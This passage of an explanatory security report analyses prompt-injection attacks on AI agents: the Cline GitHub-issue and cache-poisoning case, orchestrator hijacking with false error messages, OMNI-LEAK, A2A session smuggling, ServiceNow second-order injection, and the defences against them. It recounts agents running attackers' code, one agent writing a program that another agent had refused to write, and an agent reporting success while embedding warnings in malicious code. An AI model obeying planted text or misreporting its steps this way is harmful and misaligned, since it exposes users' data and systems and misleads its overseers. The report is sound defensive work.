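The NSA recommends separating tools that handle public data from those that handle sensitive data, and running servers for private data locally. If the calculator and the email tool had been in separate sessions, the calculator's description would not have been in the context when the agent wrote the email. Separating tools also makes each session easier to check, because the agent has fewer ways to combine tools.

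Invariant's proposed rule for GitHub limits the agent to one repository per session. With that rule in place, the agent could not have opened a private repository after reading the Pac-Man issue. Invariant sells software that enforces the rule, but the reasoning is sound and developers could enforce the same limit in other ways.

The rule would also block some legitimate work. A bug report on a public project may concern a private library, and an agent fixing the bug needs to read both repositories. This is safe only if something outside the model controls what the agent copies from the private repository into the public one. The systems for tracking data between tools, discussed later, are meant to do this.

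## From a GitHub issue to a software release: the Cline case

In Invariant's test, text in a public GitHub issue led an agent to publish its user's private data. Similar text could have let an attacker publish software in the name of Cline, an open-source coding assistant that reports about five million installations. In a real attack on 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The attacker's addition did little apparent harm, and nobody has publicly established how the attacker got the credential used to publish it.

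The two main accounts come from people with different interests. Security researcher Adnan Khan described the weakness in *Clinejection* (2026) eight days before the attack, after Cline had ignored his reports for more than five weeks. Cline's own account, Saoud Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), agrees with Khan's on how the attack could have worked.

### How Cline built and published its software

Cline keeps its code on GitHub. GitHub also runs workflows, which are lists of steps that start automatically at a set time or after an event such as a new issue. Developers use workflows to test code, build it and publish releases.

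A build usually needs many packages written by other people. To avoid downloading them every time, a workflow can save them in a cache and restore them for the next build. Each cache entry has a key, which the next build uses to find it. At the time, all workflows running on a repository's default branch, the main version of its code, shared one cache, and any of them could write to it, even one that did not need caching.

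The release workflow publishes Cline's command-line program to npm and its code-editor extension to the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, where users download them. These registries accept a release from anyone who holds the right token, so Cline stored its tokens as secrets that only certain workflows could read.

### From an issue title to the release tokens

On 21 December 2025 Cline added a workflow in which Anthropic's Claude sorted new issues and replied to them. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue. The workflow inserted the issue's title into Claude's prompt, alongside Cline's instructions, and Claude could run shell commands.

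In a GitHub issue title, Khan imitated an error message and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package appeared to come from Cline's own repository because, as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains, a change made in someone's copy of a GitHub repository is also available under the original's address. The package contained a script that ran during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect it first. Zenity used a similar trick on Claude in Chrome.

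At this point an attacker would have controlled a workflow that could read the code and edit issues, but could not change the code and had no release tokens. The next step would have been to use the shared cache. GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite a cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted Cline's packages, then save altered ones under the same keys. Since 20 November 2025 GitHub had been making these deletions immediately instead of once a day, so a single run of the workflow gave an attacker enough time to replace the packages.

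Another workflow published a test version of Cline every night at about 2 a.m. UTC. The workflow would have restored the altered packages and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens for all three registries. These tokens could also publish ordinary releases, because the two extension registries tie a token to a publisher and Cline used the same npm package for its test and ordinary versions. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that would not have stopped someone with a token from publishing directly to a registry.

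Khan reproduced only the first step, using a copy of Cline's repository and his own key for Claude. Claude ran his code in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. He did not poison Cline's cache or take its tokens. He based his account of the later steps on Cline's public workflow files and his experience with the same cache technique elsewhere. Rizwan confirms that those steps were possible.

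### The token that Cline failed to revoke

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens.

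The next day, someone emailed Khan anonymously and claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on. On 11 February Cline told him that it had replaced all its release tokens and that the old ones no longer worked.

That was true of the tokens for the two extension registries, but Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. It had checked its work on npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but the exposed token did not appear there and still worked. Six days later, someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.

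Cline later admitted to Khan that it should have investigated his warning more carefully. Testing the old token would have exposed the mistake in minutes, and Cline now requires such tests.

### What the attacker is known to have done

The attacker published version 2.3.0 at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. It differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, the AI assistant whose skills marketplace appeared in the previous section. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the unauthorised one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after its release.

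The often repeated figure of 4,000 downloads comes from Sai Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*. Likhith works for StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for software releases and says it flagged the new version within 14 minutes. The figure is plausible, since Henrik Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, counted 418,545 downloads of Cline's package over the previous 30 days, or about 4,650 every eight hours. The number of affected computers may have been lower, because one computer or automated build can download a package several times. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026).

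Likhith considered OpenClaw dangerous to install because it can run commands and its background service restarts with the computer. Plate, of Endor Labs, another security vendor, pointed out that the attacker's script neither installed nor started that service, and thought the attack looked more like a prank. Plate's reading fits this release better. But the attacker could have used the same token to install password-stealing software, and npm users were protected from that only because the attacker chose not to.

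The extension was a much bigger target because many of its users receive updates automatically. Cline checked every release from 21 December to 17 February and found no other unauthorised version on any registry.

It is less clear how the attacker got the token. Khan found unusual failures in Cline's nightly workflows between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched a known sign of Cacheract, a tool he had released to demonstrate cache poisoning. Someone had probably tampered with the cache, but Khan could not tell whether they got in through the issue-sorting workflow. Neither he nor Rizwan identifies an issue that started the attack. Different people may have tampered with the cache, written the anonymous email and published version 2.3.0.

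Many retellings leave out this uncertainty. LWN (2026), for example, carried an account that presented the issue title as the attacker's confirmed route. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* is more careful, saying that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the workflow. The issue title is still the most likely route, because anyone could exploit the weakness and similar attacks were already public.

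If the attacker used this route, the theft probably happened before Khan's disclosure, because someone who first learned of the weakness from his article would have had only about half an hour to exploit the workflow. Cline could have closed the route in early January, four weeks before the suspicious failures, if it had acted on Khan's first report.

### Where ordinary controls would have broken the chain

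Most of the controls that would have stopped this attack have nothing to do with making a model better at recognising malicious text.

| Link in the chain | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can start the agent | Accept issues only from people with write access, or have a maintainer approve each run | The agent no longer answers the public automatically |
| The agent can run commands | Allow it only to read files and use a few GitHub functions | It cannot run code to investigate a bug |
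| The release workflow trusts the shared cache | Download packages afresh for each release | A few more minutes per build |
| Test tokens can publish ordinary releases | Use separate package names and publisher accounts | More accounts to manage, and testers have to switch packages |
| A stolen npm token works from anywhere | Accept releases only from an approved workflow | No manual release if the workflow breaks |
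| The old token stays active | Try to use it after revoking it | A few minutes |
| Users install a new release at once | Wait a day or two | Urgent fixes arrive later too |

Removing shell access would have been the best first step. An agent can sort most issues by reading them, and without a shell it could not have installed Khan's package. Rizwan now describes the original setup as equivalent to giving every GitHub user a shell, the same worst-case assumption David C recommends for any agent that reads text from strangers.

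Limiting who can start the agent would also have worked, but it would remove most of the benefit of an agent that answers the public. Maintainers could instead approve each run, but *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) notes that an approved run is as exposed as an automatic one. For approval to help, the maintainer would have to spot the attack in the issue before letting the agent read it.

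*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the issue's title out of the prompt by giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text through a restricted command. However, in tests by the security vendor Aikido, attackers could almost always steal a GitHub token from a Claude workflow open to everyone, even when Claude fetched the text itself. This measure should therefore not be the only defence.

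#### Separating the cache

Cline's release workflow could have ignored the cache with almost no downside, and Cline has since made that change. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) had already described how an attacker could use GitHub's cache to move from one workflow to another.

GitHub changed the cache four months after the attack. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a workflow that outsiders can start can now read the default branch's shared cache but not write to it. This restriction appears to cover Cline's issue-sorting workflow, so the attack Khan described would probably fail at this step today. Some legitimate workflows can no longer save packages to the cache either, so their owners need a separate, trusted workflow to do it.

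This is a better place for the control than each project's settings because it protects maintainers who have never heard of cache poisoning. But trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* notes that projects remain exposed if an attacker can influence a trusted workflow that writes to the cache.

#### Replacing long-lived tokens

Cline had already set up trusted publishing, a safer way to release packages on npm. With this system, npm accepts a release from a named GitHub workflow, which receives a short-lived credential. Each release also carries a signed record of the source code and workflow that produced it. But Plate infers from the package's public data that Cline still allowed publishing with ordinary tokens, so the attacker could bypass the new system.

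Version 2.3.0 had no signed record, which is one reason StepSecurity flagged it so quickly. Users could check for one before installing, but Plate doubts they can do this by hand for the hundreds or thousands of packages a project may depend on.

If Cline had allowed only trusted publishing, the stolen token would have been useless. An attacker might still have published from inside the poisoned nightly workflow, since npm trusted that workflow, and the release would then have carried a valid signed record. Projects therefore need to protect the build as well as the token.

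### Other projects with the same weakness

Aikido had described this kind of attack before Cline added its workflow. *PromptPwnd*, by Rein Daelman, reports that Aikido found the pattern in workflows using Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference, and that it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. Daelman called the setting that opens Claude's workflow to everyone "extremely dangerous". *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025) covered the findings on 4 December, 17 days before Cline's change.

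Aikido's main example was Google's Gemini CLI project. An agent that sorted the project's issues had access to several credentials and could run only a few commands, mostly for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Aikido wrote an issue that got the agent to copy credentials into the issue's public text. Limiting an agent's commands is therefore not enough if it can still read a secret and publish text. Aikido ran the test in a private copy of the project with dummy credentials, and Google fixed the problem within four days. Aikido sells a scanner for these weaknesses and calls its work a "real-world demonstration", but it did not report a real attack or a victim.

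Wang and colleagues examined how common the problem is across 13,392 GitHub workflows that use AI, and judged 496 of them (3.7%) exploitable. They confirmed these cases by review, without attacking the projects. In 86.5% of the cases, an attacker could put the text in an issue's title or body, as in Khan's test.

Their figures also suggest that Cline's settings were unusual. Cline used the Claude Code action, a ready-made component that appeared in 5,212 workflows but was involved in only 13 of the exploitable cases. GitHub's AI Inference appeared in 795 workflows and accounted for 393 cases. The Claude action normally does not run for people without write access, but Cline had switched off that check. AI Inference has no such check. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI components the researchers examined let a project control who can start them.

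Safe defaults probably explain much of the difference, although the two components also do different jobs. AI Inference mainly returns text, which a later step may use to label or edit an issue. An attacker who influences that text often gains much less than one who can run commands, so not all of the 496 cases would let an attacker replace a project's releases.

Restricting issues would not protect an agent that reviews code from strangers. Isbarov and colleagues tested 11 attack scenarios on live GitHub workflows in their own temporary repositories, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. At least one serious attack worked on each provider's agent. The most serious attacks used the instruction files that coding agents read when they start work on a project. An attacker could add such a file to a pull request, and the agent would load it as guidance from the project's maintainers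 before starting its review.

The researchers also checked whether simulated tests in AgentDojo would have predicted their results. Of the 69 attack methods they tried, 14 worked on GitHub, and the simulation wrongly predicted that 10 of those 14 would fail. Its simulated computer lacked details of the real one, such as a file in which GitHub's software had stored an access token. To find out whether its release system is safe, a project has to test the actual workflow, with its real permissions but dummy credentials.

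## Hijacking the agent that directs other agents

Cline's issue-sorting agent could both read strangers' text and run commands. Many systems split these jobs between agents, so that the one browsing the web cannot run code, and an orchestrator passes work between them. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed how an attacker can get around this separation. One agent read a malicious web page or file, and the orchestrator then told another agent to run the attacker's code.

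The researchers ran these laboratory experiments on systems they had set up themselves. All three work at Cornell Tech and none sells a defence, though a Google research programme paid for part of the work.

### How a report becomes an instruction

When an agent finishes its part of the task, the orchestrator's model reads the agent's report and the history so far, then decides which agent to call next and what to ask it to do.

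Triedman and colleagues distinguish between data and metadata in these reports. Data is what the agent found, such as the text of a page. Metadata is information about how the work is going, such as a progress note or an error message. If a web agent reports that a page would not load, the orchestrator might try another page or ask a different agent. Being able to recover from errors is a large part of why an orchestrator is more useful than a fixed script.

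Both kinds of content reach the orchestrator as text, so an attacker can write data that looks like metadata. Suppose a user asks what is in a file saved from an email, and the orchestrator asks the file agent to open it. The attacker has written at the top of the file, in the form of an error message, that the contents are protected and can be viewed only by running the file as a program. The file agent passes this on, and the orchestrator mistakes it for a report that the file couldn't be opened, so it directs the code-running agent to run the file. In most of the tests the file contained a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker type commands on it.

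This is control-flow hijacking, because the user asked only to see a file. It is also an unusual confused deputy problem, because the file agent may do nothing wrong when it reads the file and reports what it found. The attacker's text comes from an untrusted source, but the orchestrator receives it in a trusted agent's report, which the researchers compare to laundering.

An attacker can spread the deception over several steps. In the researchers' main test, a web page led the system to download a file that contained the false error.

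### Success rates in three frameworks

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building systems of agents: Microsoft's AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They tried three of AutoGen's methods for deciding which agent acts next. With Selector, a model picks the next agent at each step. Magentic-One works similarly but also keeps a written record of the task's progress. With Round-Robin, the agents take turns in a preset order.

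The researchers tested each combination of orchestrator and model with three false error messages and two wordings of the user's request, running each pairing of message and wording ten times. Each attack figure below is therefore based on 60 attempts. They altered the code-running agent to record a success and stop just before running the attacker's program.

| Orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Older injection texts | User asks directly |
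|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

The paper's summary says that a malicious web page succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, but this seems to be an error. The figures for individual models average 67% for Magentic-One, 70% for Selector and 77% for Round-Robin. The lower averages printed for AutoGen match the results of a different test, in which the user asked the system to open a file already on the computer.

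The last two columns are comparisons. In one, the researchers planted three injection texts from earlier studies, which almost never worked. They conclude that hijacking an orchestrator is a different kind of attack from indirect prompt injection, but it is the same kind under the definition used here, because the attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read. The comparison is also uneven, because the older texts were written for other systems, while the false errors were written for these. It shows that stock phrases rarely work against these systems, but a more carefully written injection might have done better.

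When a user directly asked GPT-4o to run malicious code, it never did, and it refused outright 72% of the time. But it ran the code in 58% to 90% of attempts when the request came back as an error report. This is the best evidence that a system can fail even when its model alone would not. The finding does not extend to the two Gemini models, which ran the code in about 40% of direct requests and never refused.

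The attack's success rate varied widely with the model, the agent system and where the malicious content was placed. When the malicious file was already on the computer, Magentic-One ran it in 97% of attempts with GPT-4o, 35% with GPT-4o-mini and 3% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. MetaGPT, which had followed the web page 90% of the time with GPT-4o, ran the local file only 8% of the time. The researchers also replaced the web page with a screenshot of it, which left no text for a filter to search, and one combination still ran the code in 65% of attempts.

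Developers often run agents in a container, an isolated environment that keeps a malicious program away from the rest of the computer. The container still holds whatever the agents need for their work, which may include emails and passwords. In a test on Crew AI, the attacker's text contained instructions to compile a profile of the user and send it out. With GPT-4o in every role, the attack worked in 27% of attempts when the text was on a web page and 37% when it was in a file. Attacks that made the agents run code succeeded about twice as often, probably because stealing the profile took more steps.

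### What happened when an agent refused

In several runs, an agent noticed the danger but the system ran the code anyway. In one AutoGen system, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-browsing agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it.

In one Crew AI run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe, so it looked for a safe way to read it. It tested a method on a harmless dummy file it had created, then noticed that this was not the file the user wanted. It used the same method on the attacker's file and ran the program. In other runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported to the orchestrator that the step had succeeded.

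The orchestrator in these systems receives an agent's refusal as an ordinary report. Its job is to complete the task, so it treats the refusal like a page that failed to load and tries another way. The agent that refused has no control over the other agents, which may never be told why it stopped. A developer could add code, which the orchestrator's model cannot override, to halt the whole task whenever an agent refuses on safety grounds. That would have stopped the AutoGen run, but it would also interrupt legitimate work whenever an agent was overcautious. It would not have helped where the coding agent wrote its warnings in the code and reported success instead of refusing.

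One system hijacked itself when no one was attacking it. The researchers had asked it to describe a harmless file that happened to be in the same folder as their attack files. It finished the task, then explored the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it.

### Later tests with newer models

The four models in these experiments date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about systems built today. The same route has reappeared in work by others. Trail of Bits released its own collection of demonstrations with *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), and *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that attacks passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a test system with six agents. Attacks through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage, because compromising that one agent compromised the whole system.

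In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a system with a safeguard that most experiments leave out. Its database agent could read a private table of employees only when someone with the right privileges was using the system. For anyone else, the agent could not detect that the table existed, so an attacker gained nothing by asking for it.

The attacker instead put text in a public table, in the field for a department's name, and waited for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The database agent read the planted text while looking up the answer, then fetched the employees' social security numbers and returned them to the orchestrator with a request to forward them. The orchestrator passed the numbers to a third agent, which emailed them to the attacker. The access control worked as designed, because the database agent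 was acting for a user who was allowed to see the numbers.

The researchers wrote ten attack texts, each with a second version for an attacker who did not know how the database was organised. They ran 3,000 attempts on each of five models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four of the five leaked the numbers under at least one attack, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them all. A single leak in 3,000 attempts would be enough to count a model among the four, so "four out of five" is not the attacks' success rate.

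### The same request from a user, a document and another agent

The Cornell results raise the question of whether models trust other agents more than they trust people. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*. They gave models a command that would install malware on the computer running the agent, either in the user's own message, hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, or in a request from another agent. The paper's two versions report very different results.

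| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 17 | 18 |
| Malicious prompts tried on each route | 1 | 6 |
| Models that ran the malware for a user | 7 (41.2%) | 17 (94.4%) |
| Models that ran it from a document | 9 (52.9%) | 15 (83.3%) |
| Models that ran it for another agent | 14 (82.4%) | 18 (100%) |

The 82.4% figure for requests between agents comes from the paper's first version. Both versions tested almost the same models, though the researchers dropped one small Llama model and added GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of attempts changed more. The current version combines three forms of the command with two persuasive messages, and counts a model as vulnerable if any of the six prompts works. All these percentages are therefore shares of models that failed at least once, not the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

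The new figures weaken the paper's original argument. In the first version, twice as many models obeyed another agent as obeyed a user, which seemed to show a serious gap in how developers train models. In the current version, the difference is one model out of 18. An attacker who can try several wordings can apparently get most of these models to install malware by any route. Requests from another agent still worked best. One of the six prompts worked on all 18 models when it came from another agent, while the best prompt hidden in a document worked on 78%.

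It is also doubtful that the experiment isolates trust between agents. The researchers say they kept the agents' internal structure the same, so only the source of the request could explain the results. But in the first version's user test, they pasted in the text of an infected document and asked the agent to judge whether any of it was malicious before running it. In the agent test, they used the developer's instructions to tell the second agent that other agents would call on it to carry out operations. A model might well be more careful when asked to look for danger. In that version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and one of the Qwen models even showed the opposite pattern, running the malware from a document but refusing it from another agent.

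In a further test on three models, the researchers replaced the general command line with a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds on a network. Attacks from a user or a document still worked, because the model copied a second command into the field for the computer's address and the tool ran it as well as the check. When the request came through another agent, the attack failed on all three models because the receiving agent extracted only the address. Attacks through another agent worked again when the tool was a file-search program with a built-in option to run other programs. A tool with a harmless name can therefore be as dangerous as a command line, and its code should reject any input from the model that is not a plain address or file name.

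### A conversation with someone else's agent

In the cases so far, all the agents belonged to the same owner, and the attacker could only write something for one of them to read. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents work with agents run by other companies. An agent publishes an agent card that describes what it can do, and other agents use the card to decide whether to send it work. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates that a malicious agent's card can contain instructions for the agent that reads it, much as the description of Invariant's calculator tool did.

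A malicious agent can also attack after another agent has given it work. Unit 42, a Palo Alto Networks team, calls this agent session smuggling. It demonstrated the attack in 2025 and also published its account in Japanese, as *AIエージェントが暴走するとき*. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use, and it does not consider it a flaw in A2A, since any system that lets agents hold a conversation has the same weakness. Palo Alto Networks sells products that it says protect against such attacks.

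In both demonstrations, a user had a financial assistant that could see their investments and buy shares. The assistant sent requests for market news to a research assistant, which the attacker controlled. Before sending the news, the research assistant asked questions that looked like requests for clarification. The financial assistant's answers revealed its developer's instructions, a list of its tools and the user's earlier conversation.

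In the second demonstration, the research assistant replied with extra requirements for processing the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. The user received the news summary as usual. Unit 42 saw the other messages because it used a display made for developers. An ordinary chat window would probably have hidden them.

Unlike a planted web page, whose text is fixed in advance, a malicious agent can change its approach after each answer and ask for information in small pieces that each look harmless. It can also use what it learns. For example, the share purchase required knowing which tools the financial assistant had, and the first demonstration was a way to find out.

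Unit 42 did not try the same attacks in a single message and reports no success rates, so its tests do not show how much the conversation added. It points to earlier research in which people broke models' safeguards more easily over several turns. It also argues that MCP servers cannot mount such an attack because they usually keep no memory of earlier calls and do not use a model. But an attacker could build a server with memory and a model, and the malicious server in Invariant's WhatsApp demonstration did keep count of its uses.

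Unit 42's main recommendation is that the user confirm every important action beforehand, through a channel that no model can write to. Atlas lacked this safeguard. Confirmation is harder to do well with several agents. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) point out that an approval window may describe what the first agent intends but omit the payment or database change that another agent will make to achieve it. They used a language model to help compile their list of threats and did not test this one, but Cursor's approval window had a similar fault when it hid the stolen key.

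Another recommendation is signed agent cards, which have the same limit as signed tools. They would not have helped the financial assistant, because it was talking to the agent it meant to contact.

### Comparing each step with the task

Unit 42 also recommends recording the purpose of the user's request at the start and ending the conversation if the other agent's messages drift from it. This should catch a share purchase when the user asked for news. It is less likely to catch the questions in the first demonstration, because a research assistant has good reason to ask what the user invests in.

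The false error in the Cornell experiments is even harder for such a check to catch. The user wants to see a file, and the attacker has written a report claiming that the only way to see it is to run it. A model checking whether running the file serves the task could reasonably approve it, as the attacker intended. The check also relies on the same reports that misled the orchestrator. It would work better if it judged the step only by the user's words, because a request to see a file is not a request to run a program. But a check that strict would also block many of the recoveries from real errors that make an orchestrator useful.

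### Fixing the plan before reading anything

A more reliable approach is to decide the steps before any agent reads untrusted text. Fixing the order of the agents is not enough. Round-Robin does that, yet attacks against it had the highest average success rate of AutoGen's three options. Its code-running agent gets a turn whatever the reports contain and can see much of what the other agents have written, so an attacker only needs to influence what that agent does on its turn.

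CaMeL, a permission system discussed later, also fixes the actions in advance. A planning model receives the user's request but nothing the agent reads, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. A separate model with no tools handles untrusted text. What the agent reads can determine which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity.

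CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that using CaMeL in every agent does not make a multi-agent system safe. One of the researchers works for AI Sequrity Company, a security business.

Researchers built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2, and asked it to send a colleague called Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the information to an outside address as well. The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans, because their planning models were never given the database's contents. But the orchestrator put the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated that whole message as the user's request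 and added an email to the plan.

The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also argue formally that any hierarchy of two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity as a whole, even when every agent in it has that property, if some tool returns untrusted text, a suitable instruction can get each agent to use each of its tools, and a few similarly mild conditions hold.

The multi-CaMeL defence gives agents two channels. The orchestrator sends its instructions through one, and anything derived from untrusted text goes through the other. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions, so it can write a step that sends "the summary" to Julie without reading the summary.

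The researchers compared the designs on MultiAgentDojo, which extends the AgentDojo tests to systems of several agents, using five models from different developers. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The tiny difference between the last two rates suggests that few of the attacks targeted the boundary between agents. An attacker who knew that each agent used CaMeL would target that boundary, so the demonstration with the job applicants is better evidence for the second channel than these averages. Using CaMeL separately did stop the OMNI-LEAK attack, which has to hijack the database agent itself, but the researchers made only five attempts.

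Multi-CaMeL completed fewer ordinary tasks. The drop was modest with the strongest models and tended to shrink as models improved, presumably because a better model can plan for more of what might go wrong. However, an orchestrator that cannot read its agents' reports still cannot respond to unforeseen problems.

As with any fixed plan, planted text could still corrupt a result, for instance by making the summary praise one applicant unfairly. CaMeL can apply further rules about which data may go to whom, but the researchers switched these off for their tests. The planning model also has to trust some information, and Peters-Gill and colleagues include tool descriptions in it, so a poisoned description like Invariant's could still change the plan before the first step.

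## Agents that recruit stronger agents: ServiceNow and the passing on of authority

The OMNI-LEAK attack worked because a database agent used the access of whoever was asking it a question. A similar attack worked on Now Assist, the AI features of ServiceNow. Companies use ServiceNow to run help desks and other internal services. AppOmni, which sells security for such platforms, published a test of this attack in November 2025. A user with few permissions wrote instructions into a help-desk ticket. When an administrator later had an agent read the ticket, that agent recruited another one that could read and change other records.

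AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. The attacker stores text in a record, and the text takes effect later, when an agent working for someone with more access reads it. This form of indirect prompt injection requires very little of the attacker, since almost anyone in a company can open a help-desk ticket.

The test was a demonstration by Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, and AppOmni reported no victims. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products on an MIT website, also lists it as risk research, not an incident. AppOmni gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked. The company also had a commercial interest in the problem, since on 19 November AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard, a product for blocking prompt injection in ServiceNow's agents.

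### The ticket and the two agents

Costello gave an administrator access to two agents that came with the product. The categorising agent could read and summarise a ticket. The record agent could read, create and update tickets and similar records. He also created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's.

Acting as this user, Costello opened a ticket and wrote in its description that an agent could do its job only by first copying the description of another ticket into this one. The user had no permission to read the other ticket. Costello also wrote that an agent unable to do the copying could look for others that could.

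When the administrator had the categorising agent work on the ticket, the record agent fetched the confidential description and wrote it into the attacker's ticket. The attacker, a low-privileged user, then opened the ticket and read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to make the low-privileged user an administrator and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

This is control-flow hijacking, because categorising a ticket does not require copying a different one. As in Zenity's calendar invitation, the attacker presented the extra steps as necessary to finish the user's task.

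### The default settings that connected them

The categorising agent could reach the record agent because of three default settings:

- The language model supported agent discovery, the feature that lets one agent find and use another. Both models that ServiceNow offered for this purpose did.
- ServiceNow automatically put agents in the same team if a company deployed them to the same place, such as its standard chat window.
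- ServiceNow marked every agent as discoverable when a company published it.

If a ServiceNow agent can't complete a task alone, an orchestrator searches the team's discoverable agents for a suitable helper. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* presents this as a benefit, and for ordinary work it is. But a company that published a harmless agent and a powerful one for unrelated purposes could connect them without anyone deciding to. According to AppOmni, most administrators did not know the components behind this feature existed.

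A company can set each of an agent's tools to run autonomously or in supervised mode, where the tool waits for a person's approval. AppOmni says these attacks also require the tools to run autonomously, but it does not say whether the record agent's tools were set that way by default or Costello had changed them. In a later AppOmni test, the same agent's tool for creating records was in supervised mode. The Hacker News reported that attackers could exploit ServiceNow's default configurations. The evidence supports this well for the way the agents found each other, but less clearly for the whole attack.

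### Whose permissions applied

The attacker used their own permissions only to open the ticket and to read it afterwards. The agents did everything in between with the administrator's permissions, because a Now Assist agent by default runs as the person who started the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text it is reading.

The categorising agent was therefore acting as the administrator when it read the attacker's ticket, as was the record agent when it opened the confidential ticket and edited the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's access rules had kept the low-privileged user out of the confidential ticket, and they worked correctly throughout the attack. They did not block the agents because the administrator was allowed to do all of these things.

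The record agent was a confused deputy. Willison and Bista's rule of thumb is that an agent's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose text it reads. Following it would have prevented the theft, because after reading the ticket the agents would have had only the access of the user who wrote it, and that user could not open the confidential ticket.

### Why the built-in protection did not stop it

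ServiceNow's Now Assist Guardian feature uses a language model to detect prompt injection. AppOmni had this protection on throughout the test. But ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* explains that by default the feature only logs the attempts it detects. Blocking is a separate option, and ServiceNow advises companies to study the logs for a while before turning it on. ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection* shows that blocking was already a separate option in July 2025.

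AppOmni does not say which setting it used, so the detector may have missed the text, or it may have detected the attack, recorded it and let it continue. The test is weak evidence about how good the detector is, but it shows that a company can have the protection on and still lose data.

It would not be surprising if the detector missed Costello's text. ServiceNow says it trained the detector on techniques such as role playing, persuasion and instructions to ignore other instructions, and warns that it may not catch every attempt. Costello's text told the agent to carry on with the original task once it had done the copying, and never told it to ignore its instructions.

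### ServiceNow's reply and what changed later

ServiceNow updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly, but told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. Costello did not really dispute that, telling The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain defaults. The new warning protects only companies whose administrators read it and change their settings.

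ServiceNow has since made larger changes, though it did not present them as a response to this test. It removed the record agent after Costello reported a separate flaw. ServiceNow fixed that flaw on 30 October 2025, before AppOmni published the ticket attack. Customers can still build an equally powerful agent.

The most relevant change, in December 2025, was a new required setting called role masking, which Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes as limiting an agent to some of its user's roles, or bundles of permissions. According to ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, the setting is on by default, and without it an agent inherits all of its user's roles.

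A suitable mask would have stopped Costello's agents from making anyone an administrator, but it might not have stopped the theft of the ticket. Masks work on roles, not individual records, so an agent with a role that lets it read and edit tickets could still copy the contents of one into another.

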